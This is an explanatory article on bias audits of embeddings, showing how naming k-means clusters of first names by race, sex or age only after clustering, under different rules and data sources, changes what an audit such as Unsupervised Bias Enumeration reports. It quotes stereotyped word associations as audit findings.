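# Naming the Groups After Clustering: How a Late Choice of Demographic Attributes Distorts Bias Audits of Embeddings

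## Background: how an audit finds groups in an embedding before it names them

An embedding represents each word or text as a list of numbers, which search engines, recommendation systems and résumé-matching tools use in place of the words. A bias audit examines whether an embedding associates groups of people with particular words, for instance women's names with housework or an ethnic minority's names with crime. In the familiar kind of audit, the auditor first chooses the groups, such as a list of men's names and a list of women's names, and then tests the difference between them. In another kind, an algorithm sorts several thousand names into clusters according to how the embedding arranges them, and a second step finds the words associated with each cluster. After both steps, the auditor looks up who has the names and describes a cluster as, say, "Hispanic" or "older white women".

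In that last step, called late naming, the auditor sees the clusters, and often their word associations too, before choosing the demographic attribute (a characteristic of people such as sex, race, age or religion) that describes each cluster. The audit's statistical guarantee covers the clusters but not the names people give them, so naming can produce false findings and hide real ones. No published study appears to measure directly how often late naming changes an audit's conclusion. The concern rests on worked calculations, simulations and related kinds of audits.

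### Embeddings, similarity and clusters

A word embedding assigns every word in a vocabulary a vector, which is an ordered list of often 300 numbers. A training algorithm processes billions of words of text and adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" ends up near "doctor" and far from "gravel" without any instruction about medicine. The same process picks up other regularities in the text, including which words tend to appear around which people's names.

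The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.

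The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embeddings. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 vectors from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and found an average cosine of 0.997 between them, so by this measure nearly everything in that model is similar to everything else. In GloVe, an older word embedding, the average was 0.192. An audit therefore compares cosines within one embedding and does not interpret any single value on its own.

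Clustering groups items by closeness alone. In k-means, the most common method, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two items equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so items that are closer together also have a higher cosine similarity. For an audit, it matters that k-means always returns k clusters, even if the data don't fall into k natural groups, and that each cluster is returned as a list of items and an average vector, without a description.

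### Why first names stand for people

An embedding contains only words, so an auditor who wants to know how it treats groups of people needs words that stand for them. First names can stand for groups because societies use them to sort people as well as to tell them apart. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, a review of research on naming, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note that nearly all European naming systems give different names to girls and boys, while South Indian conventions often mark caste. In a 2004 field experiment on hiring, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 American job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name, and the candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Auditors still use names to represent groups. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse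 (2026) used pairs of first names to signal age, gender and race in a study of 300,000 responses from six language models.

The stand-in is imperfect because names indicate some characteristics and not others, which matters as soon as anyone describes a cluster. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), an audit of first-name bias, treats race, ethnicity and gender as plausibly inferable from a name, and ability and sexual orientation as much harder to infer. A name can also indicate several characteristics at once, or different ones in different countries. Gautam and colleagues point out that parents tend to give the name Andrea to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany.

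### Measuring one association

Association tests compare how close two groups of names lie to given sets of words. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that infers associations from how fast people sort paired words, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

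The test needs two equally large groups of names, X and Y, and two word sets, A and B. Every name w first receives a score, its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' total scores:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum over x in X of s(x, A, B) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

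To illustrate the arithmetic with invented cosines, let X be the names Amy and Lisa, Y the names Paul and Kevin, A the family words "home" and "parents", and B the career words "office" and "salary".

| Name | home | parents | office | salary | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Lisa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 |
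| Kevin | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 |

The women's names total 0.50 and the men's −0.20, so S = 0.70. Dividing the difference between the group averages (0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35) by the standard deviation of all four scores (0.182) gives an effect size that does not depend on the number of names. Here it is 1.92, close to the maximum possible value of 2.

A p-value measures how surprising the 0.70 is. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis of the WEAT is that the two groups of names do not differ in their closeness to the two word sets. If that is true, it should not matter which names are in which group, so one can recompute S for every way of dividing the names into two equal groups. Four names allow six such divisions. The actual one gives the largest S of the six, so the p-value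 is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with six divisions, so even a near-maximal effect cannot reach significance with four names. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 divisions, so the p-value can be much smaller. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the family and career comparison with eight names and eight words per set and obtained an effect size of 1.81 with p below 0.001.

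They warn that the "subjects" of the test are words, not people. A small p-value means that the result would be unlikely if somebody shuffled these particular names, not that a sample of people holds the association. A test can also count the wrong unit. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of embedding models for job matching, describes an initial test that treated hundreds of millions of pairs of biographies as independent observations, although they all came from a few thousand biographies. That test returned a p-value of practically zero for a difference in average cosine of 0.0046. Significance also depends on the geometry of the embedding. When Ono and colleagues evened out the spread of the vectors before testing, more than 30% of 70 WEAT results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse.

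### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% level produces a false finding one time in twenty when the null hypothesis holds. An audit that searches for associations runs hundreds of tests. With 768 tests (the number used below), about 38 would be significant by chance in an embedding with no associations.

One of the two main ways statisticians control this is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below a chosen level by dividing that level by the number of tests. With 100 tests and a 5% level, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.0005. The analyst decides which tests belong to the set. For example, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) corrects for the four racial groups within each experiment but deliberately does not correct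 across experiments.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. It is a more lenient standard that suits searches, where a few errors among many true findings do little harm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this rate at 0.05 by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m, and reporting the first k results. For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so Benjamini-Hochberg reports the first four. Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every test, reports only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds exactly for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence between them.

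Both error rates measure false findings among the hypotheses the auditor tested, so neither applies to a different hypothesis that somebody later writes next to the same p-value.

### Unsupervised Bias Enumeration

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) introduces Unsupervised Bias Enumeration (UBE), an audit in which no one has to specify the groups or the word sets. UBE takes an embedding and a list of names and produces a large table with a column for each cluster of names and a row for each category of words. Each significant cell contains the three words that tie the cluster to the category.

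The names come from the US Social Security Administration's birth records. Swinger and colleagues used the years 1938 to 2017 and kept names with at least 1,000 occurrences, which cover more than 99% of the people in the data. Many names have other meanings, and an embedding has only one vector per spelling. The vector for "May" mostly reflects the month and the verb, and the vector for "Virginia" mostly reflects the state. To remove such names, Swinger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the names from an equal number of random non-names, then dropped the 20% of names it scored as least name-like. The WEAT's inventors had made a similar cut with a simpler rule.

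Next, k-means sorts the remaining names into 12 clusters. On the embedding that Swinger and colleagues discuss most, the clusters ranged from 125 to 895 names. The auditor sets the number of clusters. Fewer clusters would merge some of these groups and more would split them, so this choice affects which groups there are to name.

A second run of k-means sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which turn out to be recognisable topics such as food, family, occupations, sport and crime. With 12 clusters and 64 categories, the table has 768 cells.

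To fill the cells, the algorithm first divides the words of each category among the clusters, giving each word to the cluster whose average vector it is most similar to. It then picks, for each cell, the three words that lie furthest in the direction of the cluster. The score of a word w from category j for cluster i is

(X̄ᵢ − μ) · (w − Āⱼ)

where X̄ᵢ is the average vector of the names in the cluster, μ the average over all twelve clusters, and Āⱼ the average vector of the category. The first bracket points from names in general towards this cluster, and the second from, say, food words in general towards this food word. Their product is large when the two point the same way. Because of the subtraction, a cluster earns no credit for a word that is close to names of every kind. For two equally large groups, Swinger and colleagues prove that the sum of such scores is the WEAT statistic up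 to a constant factor, so UBE generalises the older test to many groups at once.

Testing the three highest-scoring words in a cell overstates their significance if the test ignores how they were selected. A cell has on average about 39 words to choose from (30,000 divided by 768). If their scores were pure noise with a normal distribution, the top three would lie on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A test that treated them as three words chosen at random would then return a p-value of roughly 0.001, so almost every cell would appear statistically significant.

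UBE avoids this with what Swinger and colleagues call the rotational null hypothesis. One can picture the names as dots on a glass globe and the words as dots on a second globe inside it. If names and words are unrelated, any orientation of one globe relative to the other is equally likely. The algorithm therefore rotates the names at random, leaves the words in place, and repeats the whole word selection. It reassigns the words to the nearest clusters, picks the best three for each cell and computes the score. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value of a cell is the share of rotations whose score is at least as high as the original score, with one added to the count so that it can never be zero. Because the algorithm also picks the best three words after every rotation, the advantage of picking cancels out.

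The test also remains valid when the names have been clustered first. A rotation leaves all distances between names unchanged, so the clusters summarize the rotated names as well as the original ones. The test concerns only the alignment between names and words, which was not used to form the clusters. Other null hypotheses are possible, but this one fits what the algorithm does well.

The last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 5%. A Bonferroni correction over 768 cells would require a p-value of 0.000065, but the smallest possible with 10,000 rotations is about 0.0001, so no cell could have passed, however strong its association. The cells are not independent, because they share clusters, categories and rotations, so the 5% is a sensible working figure rather than an exact guarantee.

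Swinger and colleagues applied UBE to three public embeddings, each of which represents a word as 300 numbers. The shares and cut-offs in the table are calculated from their counts and the 768 cells.

| Embedding | Training text | Significant associations | Share of 768 cells | Largest p-value that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2v (word2vec) | about 100 billion words of Google News | 235 | 31% | 0.015 |
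| fast (fastText) | 600 billion words from the Web | 160 | 21% | 0.010 |
| glove (GloVe) | text from the Web | 442 | 58% | 0.029 |

If the 5% rate holds, about 12 of the 235 cells should be false, along with about 8 and 22 in the other two embeddings. The rest are real associations between names and words. Some are innocuous, and Swinger and colleagues say that which ones are a problem depends on the application. In the w2v table, the cluster whose most central names are Yael, Moses, Michal, Shai and Yehudis is associated with "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel". The cluster around Amanda, Renee, Lynnea, Zoe and Erika is associated with "hostess", "cheerleader" and "dietitian". Many other associations are offensive, and American crowd workers often matched the words to the same clusters as the algorithm did.

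### Why the groups come last

Swinger and colleagues deliberately left the groups open, and with good reason, since an auditor can test only the groups that come to mind. They give the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think of caste and so never examines the Indian surnames that would reveal a bias. Their own first-name clusters included one they describe as evidently Israeli, a group so small in the American population that they might not have listed it beforehand. In *What are the biases in my data?*, a Microsoft blog post about the project, one of the five authors recalls practitioners struggling with the question "How do I know what groups my system might discriminate against".

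A second reason to find groups before naming them is that a bias may affect only an intersectional group, such as young Black women. An audit that examines sex and race separately can miss such a bias, and the number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to write a test for each. Clustering does not require auditors to specify the combinations in advance. If the names of women from one generation and ethnic group sit apart from other names in an embedding, k-means can group them in one cluster.

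Swinger and colleagues also argue that many forms of discrimination are based on social constructs whose boundaries vary with context. A racial category from the US census may mean little in India, and a fixed list of groups reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it.

All three arguments support searching without fixed groups, but they do not by themselves justify any particular description of the groups found. For that, Swinger and colleagues had to go back to outside data. Under the table of clusters, they give percentages for sex and race and a mean year of birth, and note that these figures were "computed a posteriori" and had no role in forming the clusters. The blog post uses the phrase "after the fact". Keeping demographic data out of the clustering lets the method find unexpected groups, but it also means that every demographic description of a cluster is added after the last statistical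 test.

### From word lists to text embeddings

The embeddings in that study date from the 2010s, and the models in use in 2026 embed whole texts. Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) turns a passage of text, an image or a sound recording into a vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length one, and its training compares these vectors by cosine similarity. Clustering is a standard use of such models. UBE does not depend on how the vectors were produced, so an auditor can embed each name and each word as a very short text and run the same steps. With these models, the auditor must also choose whether to embed a name alone or inside a sentence, which may affect the clusters.

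Personal names still strongly influence these models. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares a two-sentence story about Alejandro, who feeds an injured bird, with two other versions. One has the same plot but calls the hero Jelani, and in the other Alejandro eats the bird. In 13 of 14 text embedding models, the version with the same name and the opposite plot was more similar to the original. That is a single example, but the paper also swaps the names of people and countries in film summaries. This lowered the average similarity between versions of the same summary to between 0.68 and 0.89, where 1 would mean that names made no difference.

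Researchers have also applied association tests to the newer models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran the WEAT on two embedding models and found that the assertive vocabulary of some job advertisements lies closer to male than to female words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. Yadav objects that a test designed for short word lists is a poor guide to how a model treats an entire résumé. The objection is fair, and it also applies to UBE, because an association between isolated names and words does not establish how a model will rank job candidates.

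*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) defines its groups before comparing any names. It chooses five ethnic groups, builds a reference vector for each from phrases such as "Arab person", and picks the names closest to one reference vector and furthest from the others. UBE instead starts with the names and describes the groups afterward, whether the model dates from 2019 or 2026.

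### A claim about a cluster and a claim about a group

The cell with "hostess", "cheerleader" and "dietitian" supports the claim that, in this embedding, the names in the cluster around Amanda and Renee are more strongly associated with these three words than they would be if names and words were aligned at random. The audit used rotations to test exactly this claim, and the false discovery rate applies to the 235 claims of this form.

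"The embedding associates women with being a hostess" is a different claim. The names in the cluster belong overwhelmingly to women, but also mostly to white people, with a mean birth year of 1983. The p-value would be the same if the auditor labeled the column "white Americans" or "people born around 1983". Testing the claim about women would require comparing women's names with men's across the whole list, including the many women's names that k-means put in other clusters. The UBE table cannot replace this comparison because the algorithm assigns each word to only one cluster, so "hostess" could not have appeared under a second cluster of women's names even if it lay almost as close to that one.

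Swinger and colleagues nevertheless write that their tests capture racial, gender, religious and age biases. They may well be right about many of these biases. But beyond the tested result, each such claim requires that the cluster represents the named group and that race, gender, religion or age, rather than another characteristic the cluster's names share, explains their association with the words. The random rotations test neither premise, and the 5% error rate does not limit how often either is false.

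## Giving each cluster a demographic name: the data and the rule

To describe a cluster as "Black" or "older white women", an auditor makes five choices, each of which can change what the audit reports: which demographic attributes to look up, which records to take them from, whether to count each name or each person once, what to compare the cluster's figures with, and which rule to use to name the cluster from those figures, such as choosing the largest group.

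Swinger and colleagues published enough figures for anyone to try the alternatives. The table lists the twelve clusters that UBE found in w2v, the embedding trained on Google News, with two central names for each. The bottom row is the average over all 6,340 names, calculated from the rows above.

| Cluster | Central names | Names | Female | Mean birth year | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
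| F1 | Amanda, Renee | 586 | 98% | 1983 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 89% |
| F2 | Janice, Jeanette | 845 | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
| F3 | Marquisha, Latisha | 697 | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 1% | 47% |
| F4 | Mia, Keva | 563 | 85% | 1982 | 10% | 9% | 11% | 69% |
| F5 | Kayla, Carsyn | 895 | 78% | 1993 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| F6 | Kamal, Nailah | 317 | 65% | 1991 | 7% | 4% | 32% | 56% |
| F7 | Daniela, Lucien | 396 | 59% | 1985 | 4% | 9% | 4% | 83% |
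| F8 | Miguel, Deisy | 582 | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| F9 | Yael, Moses | 125 | 40% | 1989 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| F10 | Randall, Dashiell | 437 | 27% | 1981 | 10% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| F11 | Dashaun, Jamell | 398 | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| F12 | Keith, Gabe | 499 | 4% | 1976 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 86% |
| All | | 6,340 | 66% | 1982 | 12% | 10% | 5% | 72% |

### What name records contain

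The figures for sex and year of birth come from the same Social Security birth records as the names. The records list sex as female or male at birth, so they don't show whether people later live as another gender. The year of birth is a mean, which can be misleading when a name was popular in two different generations. A name given mostly around 1940 and 2010, in equal numbers, has a mean of 1975, when hardly anyone received it.

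The race percentages use four US categories and count Hispanic people as one group whatever their race. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 6.1% of the US population changed how they identified their race and ethnicity between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. The categories are also coarse. US statistics of the period counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. This is probably one reason why F6, whose central names include Kamal, Maryam and Rohan, is 56% White although UBE associates it with "mosque", "hijab" and "rupees".

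The data include neither religion nor national origin. This matters most for F9, the cluster around Yael, Moses and Shai that UBE ties to "kosher", "rabbis" and "shekels". By the figures, F9 is 79% White, 40% female and fairly young. Adam Kalai, one of the algorithm's inventors, writes in the Microsoft blog post that the cluster's Israeli or Jewish character is "not evident in the percentages". Kalai recognised it because several relatives have names in the cluster. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to name the cluster from its associated words, and the name could not then serve as independent evidence about those words.

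Even a recorded attribute may not show up in first names. Swinger and colleagues found no cluster that represented Asian Americans, however many clusters they used. (F6 is 32% Asian, but its central names are mostly South Asian and Arabic.) When they clustered surnames instead, they found a cluster centered on Yu, Tamashiro and Nakamura that is 79% Asian. They suggest that Asian American naming practices explain the difference, which is plausible, since many families combine an English first name with an Asian surname. Asian Americans named Kevin or Grace, for example, slightly raise the Asian share of several clusters, but not enough to determine any cluster's name. An audit of first names therefore reveals little about Asian Americans, and its lack of findings is not evidence that the embedding treats them neutrally.

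The surname clusters also show that a single racial category can cover several distinct groups. In Swinger and colleagues' results, UBE associates the cluster around Murphy and Nagle with "whiskey" and "gardai" (the Irish police), the cluster around Romano and Pecoraro with "mozzarella" and "mobsters", and the cluster around Stein and Zucker with "bagel" and "synagogue". All three clusters are between 90% and 93% White. An auditor who named them from the Census categories would report three sets of associations with white people and miss the distinct Irish, Italian and Jewish stereotypes, which the algorithm had separated quite well.

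### Where the race percentages come from

Swinger and colleagues document the source of their figures for sex and birth year and take race by surname from the 2010 Census. They give no source for race by first name. The Microsoft blog post attributes all the figures to "US government sources", but the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns for surnames, not first names.

To fill that gap, Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled a list from mortgage applications. Lenders in the United States must record applicants' race and ethnicity, so the categories are mostly self-reported. Two facts suggest that the UBE table is based on this list. First, Tzioumis worked at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, which would fit the phrase "government sources". Second, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used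 the list to assign race to first names in the same year as the UBE paper, and two of UBE's inventors, De-Arteaga and Kalai, were on that team. This is still a guess, because the UBE paper does not cite the list.

If the guess is right, at least 2,090 of the 6,340 names that UBE clustered, about a third, had no race figures, because the list contains only 4,250 first names. The mortgage applications behind the list date from 2007 and 2010, when people born in 2000 were too young to apply. Recent and rare names would therefore be missing most often, which matters for a cluster such as F5, whose mean birth year is 1993. The published percentages would then describe the older, more common names in each cluster.

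Tzioumis started with 2.66 million first-name observations and 91,526 different names, and dropped nearly all names with fewer than 30 applicants. Thirty is not many. If 30% of 30 applicants are Black, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. For a cluster this matters little, since such errors largely cancel out over several hundred names. What does not cancel out is who applies for a mortgage. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the list with the Census:

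| Group | Share of 2010 Census | Share of mortgage list |
|---|---|---|
| White | 66.1% | 82.6% |
| Hispanic | 16.5% | 6.9% |
| Black | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| Asian | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the gap to economic inequality and to redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods, among other structural causes. The mortgage list therefore probably understates the share of people with a given name who are Black. They correct for this by multiplying each group's count for a name by the ratio of the group's total in the Census to its total in the mortgage list, then recalculating the percentages.

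A newer source, *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, uses voter files, which contain far more people, but voters are not a random sample either. In North Carolina, according to Tzioumis, Hispanic people made up about 2.5% of registered voters and 7% of adults. Since no Census list of first names exists, nobody can check directly whether the mortgage list or the voter files come closer to the population. An auditor can at least name the clusters with both and see whether any cluster's name changes.

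### Counting names or counting people

In the UBE table, each name counts once, however many people have it. American parents give girls a greater variety of names, so a list of names contains more women's names than men's. The average female share is therefore 66%, although the population is about evenly divided.

The two ways of counting can produce very different clusters. When Swinger and colleagues sampled names in proportion to how many people have them, the clusters became less diverse and mostly separated people by gender and age. One cluster could consist entirely of people named Michael. Name popularity is also uneven in Israel. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a hundred years of Israeli registry data in which names with more than 100 bearers made up under 3% of all names but covered 91% of the population.

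The choice between counting names and counting people also matters once the clusters are fixed. Suppose a hypothetical cluster has one common name (100,000 bearers, 20% of them Black) and two rare names (1,000 bearers each, 80% Black). Counting each name once gives an average Black share of (20 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 60%. Counting each person once gives 21,600 Black bearers out of 102,000, or 21%. A majority rule would therefore label the cluster Black only if each name is counted once.

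Counting names fits the UBE test better, because the cluster's average vector also gives every name the same weight. But a result for a cluster's names may then not apply to most Black men, who may have common names in other clusters.

### Whether a name can show race or gender at all

Gautam and colleagues doubt that researchers should infer race or gender from names. Their most basic objection is that researchers can't know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and that an error rate measured in one population doesn't carry over to another. The tests they cite found overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%, depending on the tool. In a survey of nearly 20,000 social science authors, name-based tools misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, but white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

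Ambiguous names cause a second problem, which has no neutral solution. If a tool estimates that 60% of people called Miaoran are women, a researcher who counts all of them as women systematically misclassifies the other 40%. Dropping such names changes the sample, most of all for groups whose names carry little information.

The third objection is that a label could refer to either a person's own racial identity or the race others perceive. These can differ, and a name may be a fair guide to only one of them. Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people's identities from their names alone.

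Defenders of the practice mostly concede these points and argue about what it should be used for. Tzioumis wants to help detect discrimination in lending, where the law often leaves regulators with no record of a borrower's race. Without estimates from names, much of that discrimination would go undetected. Kozlowski and colleagues hold that inferred race is suitable for studying groups but never for describing an individual. They also hold that researchers can remove much of the bias by not forcing each name into one category. A person with an ambiguous name then counts as, say, 0.4 Asian and 0.5 White.

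Their evidence against forced categories is strong. They sampled 300 scientific authors whose names pointed to one racial group with a probability of 70% or more, and two coders checked the inferred group against photographs and CVs. For Asian and White authors, the inference was valid even between 70% and 79%. For Black authors, many cases in that range were wrong or uncertain, and the results improved only above 90%. A single cut-off for all groups therefore undercounts Black authors and overcounts White ones. One weakness of the check, which Gautam and colleagues would point out, is that the coders judged how people looked and did not ask them.

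This dispute only partly applies to an embedding audit. Gautam and colleagues don't object to studying which concepts a model associates with names, and UBE doesn't classify individuals. But identity and perception still differ. Journalists wrote the text used to train w2v, and they sometimes mentioned and sometimes assumed the race of the people they wrote about. The embedding may therefore reflect what readers take "Dashaun" to signal more than how many people named Dashaun ticked a particular box on a form. The published percentages measure only the answers on forms, so measuring perceptions would require a separate survey. Perceptions also vary. When Swinger and colleagues asked American crowd workers to assign 36 names to the twelve clusters, only 37% of attempts got more than half right.

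### Five naming rules applied to the same twelve clusters

UBE ties F11 to "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault", an association that crowd workers rated among the most offensive in the study. The five most central names in F11 are Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon, Davonta and Demetrius, which most American readers would call Black men's names. The cluster is 5% female, 32% Black and 59% White.

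Under a majority rule, a cluster takes the name of the group that makes up more than half of it. Ten of the twelve clusters are then named White and F8 is named Hispanic. F3 is 48% Black and 47% White, so it has no name, and no cluster is named Black. The audit's main finding would be that the embedding associates white men with aggravated robbery.

A largest-group rule requires only that a group be bigger than the others. It changes the label of one cluster, F3, which becomes Black by one percentage point. F3 has 697 names, so one point is equivalent to about seven names. K-means starts from random positions, and a different start could easily move that many.

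Neither rule accounts for how common each group is in the whole list. A relative rule does, and might name a cluster after any group whose share of the cluster is at least twice its share of the list. The full list of 6,340 names is 11.9% Black, 10.3% Hispanic and 5.4% Asian, so the thresholds are 23.9%, 20.6% and 10.9%. Under this rule, F3 and F11 are both labeled Black, F8 stays Hispanic, and F6 becomes Asian, which makes the headline about robbery a claim about Black men.

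The rule also labels F4 Asian, because its Asian share is 11% and the threshold is 10.9%. The cluster is 69% White, and its central names are Mia, Keva, Hillary, Penelope and Savanna. UBE associates it with "supermodel", "beauty queen" and "stripper", so an auditor who applied the rule mechanically would report that the embedding sexualises Asian women. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share may be below the threshold.

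The names also depend on which average the auditor doubles. Doubling the Census shares gives the same names as doubling the average over the list. Doubling the shares in the mortgage data gives thresholds of 8.4% for Black and 12.6% for Asian. F4 is then named Black instead of Asian, and F10, the cluster around Randall and Dashiell, is also named Black.

Under the doubling rule, white people can never appear in a headline, because their average share is 72% and no cluster can be 144% White. The rule also excludes women, whose average share is 66%, whereas F10, F11 and F12 easily qualify as men's clusters. Doubling the odds instead of the share avoids this problem. The odds of a share p are p / (1 − p), so doubling the odds of a 72% share gives about 5.1, which corresponds to a share of 84%. F1, F2, F5 and F12 reach that White share, though F2 only just does.

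| Naming rule | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | No name | Group in the "aggravated robbery" headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | ten clusters | none | F8 | none | F3 | white men |
| Largest group | ten clusters | F3 | F8 | none | none | white men |
| Twice the average share (list or Census) | none | F3, F11 | F8 | F4, F6 | seven clusters | Black men |
| Twice the share in the mortgage data | none | F3, F4, F10, F11 | F8 | F6 | six clusters | Black men |
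| Twice the average odds | F1, F2, F5, F12 | F3, F11 | F8 | F4, F6 | F7, F9, F10 | Black men |

The words, clusters and p-values are the same in every row. F9 is named White in the first two rows and is unnamed in the others. No further rule could name it Jewish or Israeli, because the figures don't contain that information.

For an audit of first names, a relative rule is easier to defend than a majority rule, because first names indicate some groups more reliably than others. When Tzioumis tested the mortgage list on 20,000 other applicants, half of the Hispanic applicants had a first name that was at least 65% Hispanic. Most of the Black applicants had a first name that was less than 20% Black, so 32% is a very high figure. Even if an embedding separated Black Americans' first names as well as possible, hardly any large cluster could be mostly Black, and an audit using the majority rule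 would nearly always find nothing.

Few readers of the phrase "Black names" will imagine a cluster that is 59% White. A more accurate description is that UBE ties the three crime terms to a cluster of men's names with an average Black share of 32%, compared with 12% for the whole list. This wording is clumsy, but it lets readers judge the label for themselves.

### When the source and the embedding change too

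A cluster's label can depend on the data source as well as the rule. If the race figures do come from the mortgage list, they can be adjusted with the correction that Kozlowski and colleagues use, which multiplies Black counts by about 2.95 (12.4 / 4.2) and White counts by about 0.80 (66.1 / 82.6). Applied to F11 as a whole, the correction raises the Black figure from 32 to 94 and lowers the White figure from 59 to 47, which makes the cluster 61% Black after rescaling to 100%. This is roughly an upper limit, because the correction works name by name and doesn't change a name whose bearers all belong to one group. The corrected share could lie anywhere between 32% and about 61%, and narrowing that range requires the figures for the individual names. F11 might therefore be Black even under the majority rule, and the headline about white men might result from who applied for a mortgage in 2007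 and 2010.

The pattern in F11 also appears in other embeddings. In fastText, Swinger and colleagues found a cluster around Marquell, Antwan and Dakari that UBE links to slurs. The cluster is 34% Black and 61% White, so both the majority rule and the largest-group rule label it White. It counts as Black if the threshold is twice the fastText average of 10%. In GloVe, no cluster is more than 15% Black, and none reaches twice the GloVe average. An auditor using the twice-average rule would therefore report nothing about Black names in GloVe, the embedding with the most significant associations of the three.

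Comparisons between embeddings are especially fragile. Swinger and colleagues also ran UBE on a version of w2v that an earlier team, which included Kalai, had processed to reduce its gender bias. This version contains a cluster around Shaneka, Dondre and Laquanda that is 49% Black, 45% White and 49% female, and UBE ties it to the same three terms for robbery and assault. Under the largest-group rule, these terms go with white names before the processing and with Black names afterwards. This change is more likely to have occurred because k-means, with less gender information to work with, put men's and women's names into the same cluster than because reducing the gender bias created a racial one. In the original w2v, k-means had split many such names between F11, which is 32% Black, and F3, which is 48% Black.

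### The biographies study: "white" and "non-white"

Romanov and colleagues used a cruder naming method in their study of online biographies, but they also had less need for a good one. They averaged the vectors for each person's first name and surname, then sorted these averages into 12 clusters with k-means. To describe the clusters, they divided people into "white" and "non-white".

The team classed a first name as white if more than half of the people with that name in the mortgage list were white, and classed surnames the same way using Census data. If a person's two names fell in the same category, the team assigned the person to it, and otherwise it picked one of the two categories at random with even odds. By this measure, six clusters were mostly "white", three were mostly "non-white" and the other three were more balanced.

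Romanov and colleagues defend the 50% cut-off for first names by noting that 90% of the names have a white share above 70% or below 30%, so a slightly different cut-off would move few of them. This is a good defense of the exact cut-off, but the two categories still merge different groups. The researchers found by reading through one "non-white" cluster that it consisted mostly of Asian names. On the twelve w2v clusters, a 50% cut-off would label both F3 and F8 "non-white", although one is 48% Black and the other 70% Hispanic, and would label F11 "white". The researchers themselves call their binary categories "unrealistic, reductive simplifications".

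The labels distort the results less in this study because the method works without them. Romanov and colleagues wanted a classifier that predicts a person's occupation or income equally well for everyone. During training, they penalised it for differences between clusters in the probability it gave to the right answer, regardless of which groups the clusters represented. They tested this on census income records, to which they added invented first names matching each person's recorded race and sex, and measured the gap between groups in the share of people classified correctly. With the stronger of two penalties, the racial gap fell from 0.120 to 0.085 and the gender gap from 0.299 to 0.259, while overall accuracy hardly changed (from 0.795 to 0.793). With the weaker penalty, the racial gap did not shrink.

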